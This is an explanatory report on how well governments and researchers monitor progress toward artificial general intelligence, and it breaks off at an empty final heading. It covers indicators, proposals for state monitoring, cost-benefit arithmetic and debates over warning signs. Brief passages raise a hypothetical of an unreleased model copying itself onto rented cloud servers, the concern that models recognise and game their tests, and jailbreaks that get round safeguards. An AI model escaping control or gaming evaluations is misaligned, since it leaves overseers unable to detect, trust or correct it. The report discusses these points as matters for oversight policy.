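# Is society adequately monitoring progress toward artificial general intelligence, and how often should forecasts be revisited?

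## What it means to monitor progress toward AGI

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all intellectual work. As of December 2026, the strongest public AI systems do work that only specialists could do a few years ago, and the companies that build them have stronger systems they have not released. There is no agreed test for whether any of these systems is AGI, or for how far off AGI is.

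Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post for the company's newest models, says their results include solutions to two open problems in black hole physics and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 30 hours and which a computer can check line by line. The lack of a test for AGI became a problem in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI was here. Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

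Researchers also dispute the definition of AGI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, defines it as AI that can perform "all or almost all cognitive tasks". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires only that it can do most economically valuable work. (Language models wrote most of that study's prose, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses AGI as shorthand for systems that could automate most cognitive labour. These definitions are similar but not equivalent. A system that could do most economically valuable work but failed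 at many other cognitive tasks would be AGI under the RAND study's definition but not under the Safety Report's.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three events, which may happen years apart. A capability exists once some system can perform the task at all, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms build that capability into products and routines that many people use. Social change begins when large-scale effects appear in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

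GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September claims, is a small example of the gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, concluded that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was still setting out the safeguards that a release would need. The date such a capability first exists matters more to network defenders than the launch date, because the model could get out earlier through theft or accident.

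Deployment also comes in degrees, so a single deployment date can mislead. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and offers Mythos to biomedical research and cybersecurity organisations that apply for access.

It is uncertain how long the gaps last. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Bengio and colleagues report that the leading AI systems had at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. Very capable systems might also help with their own rollout. Electrification is therefore decent evidence that a gap will exist, but it is a poor guide to the gap's length.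 Such a gap does explain why some forecasts that seem to conflict are compatible. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Which event to watch depends on the policy it will inform. Policy on jobs and retraining can mostly follow observed effects, while policy on dangerous capabilities has to start from the capability itself. But the RAND study acknowledges that legislatures need years to set up wider unemployment insurance or retraining schemes, so a government that waits for layoffs before starting this work will start too late.

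### Kinds of indicator

Monitoring progress toward AGI means repeatedly measuring indicators to notice changes. Indicators are observable quantities that help show how close AGI is. Leading indicators change before AGI arrives, and lagging indicators change afterward. The best-known kind of measurement is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems.

Most of this effort goes into frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. The term is relative, which makes it hard to apply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, and allows its boundary to shift with the tools and permissions that people give a model. Legislators tend to prefer a numerical threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, as described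 in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), sets it at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Regulators can apply such a threshold more easily than a judgement about capability, but the same amount of computing can produce quite different capabilities, and a developer can aim to stay just below the threshold.

Indicators fall into four families.

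The inputs to AI development are chiefly computing power and money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate it doubles every nine months. Sarma and colleagues rate computing trends among the most robust signals available, meaning that the evidence is consistent and independent. This does not mean that anyone can use the trend to predict when AGI will arrive, because computing power is necessary for capability but does not guarantee it.

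Capabilities are what systems can do under test. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. A score is meaningful only in comparison with earlier and later scores, and a high one does not show that a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

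A separate family of measures covers the automation of AI research, meaning the share of that work that AI systems do themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into having and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. One measure it proposes is the capital share of research spending. If machines take over more of the work, more of the budget should go to computing and less to salaries, although a rise in chip prices could have the same effect. These measures are grouped separately because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems then do so faster. Whether the loop has begun is a matter of interpretation. Some observers expect AI's growing role in the companies' research to lead to full automation and a sharp acceleration, while others regard it as a mundane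 extension of existing software tools, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Use and effects appear last. One indicator of use is the count of 700 million weekly users, but this total doesn't show how widely use varies by country. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while Bengio and colleagues think the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. National productivity statistics are a slow indicator of effects. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found gains for some workers but none yet in the aggregate figures.

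Across these families of indicators, the earlier signals tend to be less directly tied to AGI. Spending on chips moves early but is only loosely connected to AGI, while productivity figures are much closer to what people care about but arrive after the change has happened. The automation of AI research seems to be the exception, since it is an early signal with a fairly direct connection to rapid progress. For that reason, the RAND study calls it the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. Unfortunately, the best data on it belong to the AI companies.

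### Monitoring and forecasting

Monitoring progress toward AGI means finding out what is true now, while forecasting means estimating what will be true and when. A good forecast of AGI gives probabilities over a range of dates.

Monitoring and forecasting often appear in the same paragraph and can be hard to tell apart. AISI, for example, cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the time horizon of AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR monitored this length and found that it was doubling about every seven months. AISI then observes that systems would complete month-long tasks by 2030 if the trend continued, which is a forecast because it assumes the trend will hold. METR's next measurements could test that assumption. Its December 2025 estimate for the model Claude Opus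 4.5 was nearly five hours, above the trend line.

Forecasters use measurements as data and to judge when to revise, and their forecasts help identify what is worth measuring. Measurements are easier to check than forecasts. A second laboratory can rerun a benchmark, but no forecaster has a track record on AGI, because by most accounts it has not been achieved yet. Better measurements alone also do not make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing.

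Some writers conclude that governments should rely less on forecasts. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) contrasts the usual practice of predicting first and then acting with "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises in advance to take a certain step if a test finds a certain capability. These commitments don't require anyone to predict when the capability will appear, but they depend more on monitoring, because someone has to choose the right test and run it.

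### What counts as adequate

Disaster agencies have worked on a similar problem for decades. The entry *early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines such a system as combining four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. If one element fails, the whole system can fail, as when a gauge detects a flood but nobody warns the town.

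Monitoring of AGI has a similar structure but different weak points. It is adequate if somebody measures something valid, the people measuring have access to the systems that matter, somebody interprets the result in time, and somebody can act on it. It is inadequate if any of these conditions fails. As an illustration, if each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together about 41% of the time. Strong work on one condition, such as a better benchmark, can therefore leave monitoring poor overall.

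Measures of progress toward AGI are of doubtful validity partly because it is unclear what they should measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that it is hard to know how close AGI is while people remain unsure how to measure general intelligence. Even for the narrower target of AI research, the benchmarks that Chan and colleagues reviewed mostly test software engineering and leave out much of the rest of the work, such as deciding which ideas are worth testing.

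Access is a problem because companies often use a new model internally before they release it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that this internal use tends to involve the most capable versions and is among the least regulated. A monitor who tests only public products is therefore not testing the most advanced models. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if officials cannot see how models are being developed, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous one before they know it exists.

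Even a valid result from the right model has to be interpreted. AI systems are excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones, so a system that beats people in 80% of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Some patterns also appear only across companies. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, that is discovered at one company and works on similar systems elsewhere before any single firm's review has caught up. Results also have to be interpreted soon enough to be useful. The RAND study argues that an annual assessment will be too slow if the largest changes arrive in the late 2020s.

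The last link is action, which Mehta treats as a separate problem from discovery, by analogy with bank regulation before 2008. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* offers a way to test this link without predicting anything. If an unreleased frontier model copied itself out of its company and onto rented cloud computers today, who would detect it? Which agency would be responsible, whom should it consult, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? A government that cannot answer these questions is not prepared to act, however good its data. Even a government with the necessary powers must decide when to use them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

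Much of the disagreement about monitoring is about which of these links can be made to hold. Supporters of regular government monitoring think all four can, provided that states pay for measurement, require companies to report, and decide in advance who responds. Others expect that there will never be an agreed warning, because capabilities arrive unevenly and people will dispute each milestone as it is reached. A third group would track AI's use and effects instead of AGI, because they consider these easier to observe and closer to what policy can change.

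## The case for regular monitoring by governments

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made the first full argument that states should measure AI progress themselves, and keep doing it. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. The paper is about AI in general and never discusses AGI by name, but later writers have applied much the same reasoning to frontier models.

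### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark begin with facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic fake videos), which caught governments off guard even though researchers had been working on the underlying technology for well over a decade. A government that followed the published results could have prepared. Instead, officials convened experts after a problem had appeared. This was slow, and it left gaps because officials often need continuous data to know what to ask the experts.

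The proposal covers two kinds of measurement. The first is testing AI products already on the market for bias, reliability and potential for harm. This was modeled on a 2019 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results instead of occasional audits like NIST's.

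The other kind of measurement tracks research that has not yet reached the market, and it matters more for AGI. Governments would follow publication counts, benchmark scores, the size of training datasets, funding and computing power. Researchers had recently found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it performs. Whittlestone and Clark thought these gave a rough idea of what future systems would be able to do.

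Governments would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. This work would stay in government because in-house teams are more likely to answer the questions policymakers have, and their staff can advise the rest of government. Universities and companies could do the more specialised work under contracts or grants.

Whittlestone and Clark name six uses for monitoring results. Governments could check products against regulations, publish rankings so that firms compete on qualities such as fairness, standardize impact assessments, compare countries, direct research funding, and get early warning of risks and opportunities. For early warning, for example, they suggest tracking where large amounts of computing power are used, since that shows who is likely to build highly capable systems.

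A footnote limits the proposed monitoring to what an ordinary customer can buy. Governments would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information. This limit probably made the proposal easier to accept in 2021, but it now excludes the unreleased models that matter most.

### What only a government can do

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) drops this limit. The institute, a British research body, reviewed the private and academic projects that already tracked AI and found them useful but fragile. Annual reports quickly went out of date. A public database of AI incidents relied on news stories and volunteers, so it overrepresented spectacular failures. Epoch AI's database of more than 500 models relied on what developers chose to publish, so it missed unreleased models.

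Filling some of these gaps requires state power. A government can require every developer to report the same facts in the same format, and can make cloud computing companies collect documentation from customers who train models. It can receive commercially sensitive information in confidence, and demand it by law if companies refuse. It can also pool findings with other governments. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a survey of algorithm auditors, almost all of whom said their biggest obstacles were companies' reluctance to take part and weak enforcement powers. A regulator with a legal right to inspect has neither problem. One pilot the institute suggested was for developers to tell the British government when they planned a large training run.

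*The Closing Window* proposes more demanding measures, with mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legal protection for employees who raise concerns. Reporting would have to start before any company has a system that can automate AI research.

Even so, governments do not need to do the testing themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public agencies are poorly placed to do most of it, since frontier systems change quickly and auditors need specialist skills and extended access to private data. It recommends the arrangement used in financial auditing, where private firms do the audits and public authorities set and enforce the rules. This is compatible with the 2021 proposal, which allowed for contractors, but it narrows the case for government involvement to work that requires the power to compel companies, which only a state has.

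Parts of the 2021 proposal are now in place. The British government tests frontier models itself and publishes the trends in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order in the United States that set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities.

### The argument and its premises

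Applied to AGI, the case for public monitoring has five premises:

1. Good policy needs current information about what AI can do.
2. AI companies hold most of that information.
3. Companies have reasons to share it selectively.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity to measure AI.
5. Measuring costs little compared with being surprised.

If all five hold, governments should start building this capacity now and keep it running, whatever they believe about when AGI will arrive.

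Supporters often compare AI monitoring with measurements that governments already rely on. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to inflation figures, which condense thousands of prices into one number, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, points to carbon dioxide readings and COVID-19 tests. The inflation comparison is a bit generous, because AGI has no equivalent to economists' broad agreement on what inflation is or to central banks' standard response to it.

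The events of June 2026 are better evidence for regular monitoring. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within days the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials never formally explained the order, as Bailey (2026) notes in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*. Anonymous sources said the reason was a way around Fable's safeguards, but the same weakness existed in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. If officials had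 had routine test results, they could have checked quickly whether the problem was new.

Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that, without public monitoring, new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The June order fits this prediction, except that it was an executive action and not a law.

However, information alone does not produce good decisions. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found the US government largely unprepared for the hacking abilities of two models released earlier in 2026, despite more than a year of warnings. The government also had an office for testing frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI was only peripherally involved in the June decisions, which resulted from a contest for influence among people close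 to the president. Whittlestone and Clark's greatest fear for their own proposal was a similar failure, in which the measurement body had no real connection to the people who make decisions. They recommended starting with small projects, each tied to a policy need and to named officials.

The premise that companies hold information governments lack is stronger than it was in 2021, when Whittlestone and Clark could say that the AI field routinely produced public data. Two years later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware and the computing power used to train it. IFP says that companies now keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret because of competition, and that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and sanitised.

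A deeper objection is that the companies may not have the information either. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates facts that a company is hiding from facts that nobody can establish. Disclosure helps with hidden facts, but it helps much less once a model can recognise and game its tests, because the company's own results are then unreliable too. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but AI inspectors have no equivalent for a model's abilities. The objection seems right, but it applies mainly to relying on reports. Governments can still count chips and record how much computing power a company uses. The objection also gives them a reason to start monitoring while models are easier to test.

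AI developers can be selective about what they share, and Sarma and colleagues describe two examples. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released. Outside testers also often get much lower scores than developers report for the same models.

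Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing the details of a powerful model can help competitors copy it and criminals misuse it. The Ada Lovelace Institute responds that an elected government has the legitimacy to decide which information is too dangerous to spread.

But governments also share selectively. CAISI, since renamed, has stopped publishing its research, and officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified threshold for which models need early government access and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. Selective sharing is therefore a reason for independent measurement, and a government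 body is independent only if it can publish findings its own government dislikes.

The capacity to monitor AI takes time to build. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the institute published its first trends report in December 2025, after two years of research on more than 30 systems. Money does not remove the delay. Clark, drawing on the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, says that evaluation work is short of people because it is less glamorous than building models and requires an unusual mix of technical and policy skill. Capacity is also easy to lose. CAISI's parent department hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, and the next director resigned after a few months.

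If capacity takes years to build, people usually conclude that governments should begin early. But some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that, if they are right, many preparations would be ready too late. Sarma and colleagues see this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to prefer measures that work quickly, such as reporting rules, over new institutions.

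IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its assigned work, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Of that, $13.7 million would pay for continuous monitoring and running tests. CAISI's funding for 2026 was about $15 million, including part of a temporary loan. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre and estimates that it would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run.

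IFP's figure may be too low because IFP assumes that tests can run for many years without major updates. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too high to tell apart. Even several times IFP's figure would be small for a national government, though. It is harder to judge what other drawbacks monitoring might have, and how they compare with the harm of going without it.

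### The asymmetry of costs

Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulators may respond chaotically, and the country may fall behind better organised rivals. If it arrives in 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, all of which are useful anyway.

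The first objection to monitoring is that money and staff devoted to a speculative event are not available for present problems. Premature rules could do more harm, because large companies can absorb compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up, and restrictions on open-source models could concentrate power in a few firms. These losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The argument for precaution also has no clear limit, since a large enough possible catastrophe can justify almost any measure, however burdensome.

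A simple calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Every number here is illustrative except the annual budget, which is IFP's. A government is deciding whether to fund monitoring for five years at $84 million a year, or $420 million in total. If AGI arrives in that time and the government is unprepared, the country loses $100 billion. Monitoring would prevent 10% of that loss, or $10 billion. If *p* is the probability that AGI arrives within the five years, monitoring pays when

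*p* × $10 billion > $420 million,

which means when *p* is above 4.2%. At a probability of 10%, the government spends $420 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. At 2%, the expected saving is only $200 million, and it should keep its money.

The verdict flips at a very different probability if one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Monitoring pays if the probability of AGI within five years is above |
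|---|---|
| Monitoring prevents 10% of the loss | 4.2% |
| The results are also worth $300 million to other policies, whether or not AGI arrives | 1.2% |
| Monitoring also leads to bad rules, which cost $5 billion if AGI does not arrive in time | 36% |
| Officials rarely act on the results, so monitoring prevents only 1% of the loss | 42% |

Doubling the budget would raise the first threshold only to 8.4%, while bad rules or inattentive officials would raise it to around 40%. So someone who thinks early AGI is fairly unlikely could support monitoring on its own but oppose it as the first step towards regulation.

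The example also shows why the argument can seem to justify anything. If the loss is $100 trillion instead of $100 billion, the first threshold falls to 0.0042%, or about one chance in 24,000. The conclusion then depends almost entirely on the guess about the size of the catastrophe rather than on the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues resolve the dispute by favouring investments that are valuable in every scenario, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, so governments that adopt them should state that assumption and reassess the requirements as evidence comes in. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies a similar test, under which a policy must cost little or bring clear benefits even if AI never automates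 AI research. The table lists benefits of this kind as "other benefits", worth $300 million. If they reached $420 million, monitoring would pay for itself even if the chance of early AGI were zero.

This is a good reason to fund some monitoring, but it doesn't show how much to fund. Almost any budget for testing AI will have some value in every scenario, so it is more useful to ask what the next increase would buy. IFP also estimates that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, which means the full version would cost an extra $290 million over five years. With a 10% chance of early AGI and a possible loss of $100 billion, that extra money is worth spending only if it prevents at least another 2.9% of the loss or brings equivalent benefits elsewhere.

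## The case that no agreed warning will come

Supporters of government monitoring count early warning among its main benefits. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that no warning of AGI will be clear enough for everyone to accept. The essay disputes the view that AGI is so distant that work on its risks can wait. People who hold this view need some later event as a signal to start, and Yudkowsky argued that no such signal will come before AGI exists.

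### The smoke experiment

The argument starts from a social psychology experiment. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out questionnaires in a room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, and others sat in groups of three students, none of whom had been told about the smoke.

| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
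|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| One student with two calm actors | 10% |
| Three students, none of them actors | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

Most surprisingly, nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight real groups, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each of the three students had behaved like a student alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Eight groups is a small sample, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Groups were also slower to notice the smoke. Lone students saw it within about five seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20, according to a college textbook from CNM.

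Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking how the others are reacting. Because the others are acting calm too, everyone concludes that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm breaks this deadlock. Yudkowsky thinks people leave when it rings because it creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Nobody then looks foolish for walking out. The fire alarm's strength as evidence doesn't explain why people leave, because most alarms are false, which makes a ringing bell weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. If people stayed in their seats through the smoke because they thought a fire was unlikely, they should be even more reluctant to move for the bell.

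The essay offers a test for readers who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but find this too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else believes the same number and agrees on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, their doubt was about other people's opinions and had little to do with AGI.

### Why every sign would be open to dispute

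Inventors have sometimes badly misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks "fifty years" often means only that the speaker can't yet see how to do it, which feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two.

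These two cases show that experts can fail to foresee a breakthrough they are about to make, but not how often this happens. To know that, we would also have to count the inventors who saw success coming and the many who expected it too early.

Fermi's case also offers some encouragement for monitoring. Yudkowsky accepts that three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was far off, because by then he was following all the relevant work. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. That is a reason to give monitors access to the leading companies. But inspectors who have to keep their findings secret can't create common knowledge, so they could warn a government without warning anyone else.

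Researchers also misjudge the distance to AGI because they go by how hard their work feels. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that one computer science student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because companies don't pay experts to do what has become easy. So a researcher who waits for the work to feel easy before concluding that AGI is near will reach that conclusion very late.

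Even a spectacular result is hard to interpret. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, and the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people expected that a chess champion would need something like general intelligence. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they learned much more about chess than about progress in AI. AlphaGo's success at the board game Go was different, in Yudkowsky's view, because its methods were more general. But anyone could still say that Go was easier than expected, and nobody could prove them wrong.

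Yudkowsky also doubts that people who call AGI distant have worked out why. At one conference, a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that it was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another suggested scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within a few months a new paper reported up to 70%. People who struggle to say what AI will be unable to do in two years have little basis for making the same prediction about twenty. This is a good point, but it applies equally to people who are confident that AGI is near.

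Yudkowsky concludes that people who wait for a consensus will start too late to help much, if they start at all. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would think it sensible to put off all preparation until it was closer.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who has run large surveys of AI researchers, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* that people don't usually escape danger in the way Yudkowsky describes, even in a fire.

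Real fire alarms often fail to make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a person in a warden's vest told them to go. Grace guesses that alarms mainly help by waking people up or alerting those who haven't seen the fire. They can also give people a reason to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement, such as an order from the building's management. Such reasons vary in strength, so a society could have some of them for AGI without a single decisive event.

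Grace also questions whether embarrassment about fear explains the experiment. Most students who ignored the smoke said afterwards that they hadn't thought it was a fire. They suggested steam or smog, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, participants heard what seemed to be someone having a seizure in another room. A Macmillan textbook reports that 85% of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help before the seizure ended, against 31% of those who thought four others were listening. These participants could not see each other, so they had less reason to worry about looking scared. Grace suspects that the cause is a more general reluctance to stand out, which also makes it hard to wear a cape in public or correct a professor's equation.

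If Grace is right, the remedy changes. Common knowledge gives privately alarmed people permission to show their alarm, but people who have sincerely concluded from everyone else's calm that nothing is wrong need better evidence, which a monitoring body can supply.

In *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town, and found that bystanders usually intervene. But a street fight is more obviously dangerous than smoke from a vent. Crowds may freeze mostly when a danger is ambiguous, and Yudkowsky expects the signs of AGI to be ambiguous.

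Grace thinks groups usually respond to ambiguous danger by escalating gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another says yes, and a third gets up to look. Something similar happened with the ozone layer. A few worried scientists investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Similarly, a handful of researchers raised concerns about certain recombinant DNA experiments, which grew into the Asilomar conference on the risks, although some scientists opposed it to the end.

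However, these examples don't show that escalation is fast enough for AI. In a footnote, Grace admits to being more worried about AI than most people, and suspects that society will act together only when it is too late. Her view is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than it seems. He expects people to stay about as doubtful as they are now until the end, while she expects their concern to rise, perhaps too slowly.

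Grace also points out that people build fire alarms and decide what they mean, so anyone who thinks the lack of one for AGI matters should try to make one. They could choose measurable benchmarks before there is social pressure about the answer, and get respected authorities to say in advance what precautions each result would justify.

### Choosing the warning signs in advance

A method for choosing such signs appeared the same year. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, name it after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous air. It has four steps:

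1. Choose the outcome that needs a warning. In their main example this is "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that performs as well as an average adult on the main cognitive abilities that economically relevant tasks require.
2. Ask experts for milestones on the way there. The questions should stay within each person's expertise, so a machine learning researcher describes what current methods can't do, and each limitation becomes a milestone.
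3. Draw the dependencies. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
4. Look for milestones that unlock many others, or that block the only route to an important one. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried this by interviewing 25 experts in fields such as computer science, neuroscience and cognitive science, which produced more than 30 milestones. They drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion that the method calls for, and describe the map as far from definitive. They identified three candidate canaries from it. One was the ability to represent the separate parts of a scene or sentence and recombine them. Another was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and change it later. The third was "positing unobservables", such as recognising that someone has an intention, which can't be observed directly.

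A small piece of the map shows how the selection works. These arrows follow Cremer and Whittlestone's, with most of the milestones left out:

- Abstract representations → flexible memory and concept formation
- Flexible memory → reinterpreting old data, continual learning, and coping with environments where rewards are rare and delayed
- Concept formation → positing unobservables → causal reasoning

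In this illustration, the outcome requires all four abilities at the ends of these chains: reinterpretation, continual learning, coping with rare rewards, and causal reasoning. The table shows how many of the four depend on each earlier milestone. The last column shows the counts if researchers discover a shortcut that lets a system learn causal reasoning directly from huge amounts of text.

| Milestone | Arrows leading out | Final abilities that need it | The same, with the shortcut |
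|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract representations | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Flexible memory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept formation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positing unobservables | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Flexible memory has the most arrows leading out of it, but everything else depends on abstract representations. The choice between them as warning signs is partly about timing. Abstract representations come first, so they would give the earliest warning, but the outcome might still be distant because more work would remain. Flexible memory would give a later, more specific warning.

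The shortcut shows how a canary can fail. Once a system can learn causal reasoning without anyone first solving concept formation or positing unobservables, a government watching only those two would see no change while AI became good at causal reasoning. Flexible memory is unaffected as a canary because the shortcut doesn't touch any of the abilities that flexible memory leads to. A useful test of any proposed canary is therefore how many new routes it would take to make it useless.

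AI systems may already have passed a canary without any moment when experts agreed that they had. In the original map, mathematical reasoning depends on the canary about separating and recombining parts. AI systems now do research-level mathematics, so they must have passed that canary if the map was right, or learned to do mathematics another way if it was wrong. It is hard to tell which, because Cremer and Whittlestone defined the milestones in words and gave no test for when a system had reached one. Yudkowsky's problem therefore returns, since experts can agree on the map and still argue about where AI is on it.

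Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that experts will have to revise the map as research continues, and that some canaries might come only shortly before the outcome, leaving little time to prepare. They would accept some false alarms, because spending a little too much on monitoring is better than missing a major change. That is reasonable if the warnings go to specialists, but false alarms to the public do additional harm because people learn to ignore warnings that are repeatedly wrong.

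### What happened when the signs came

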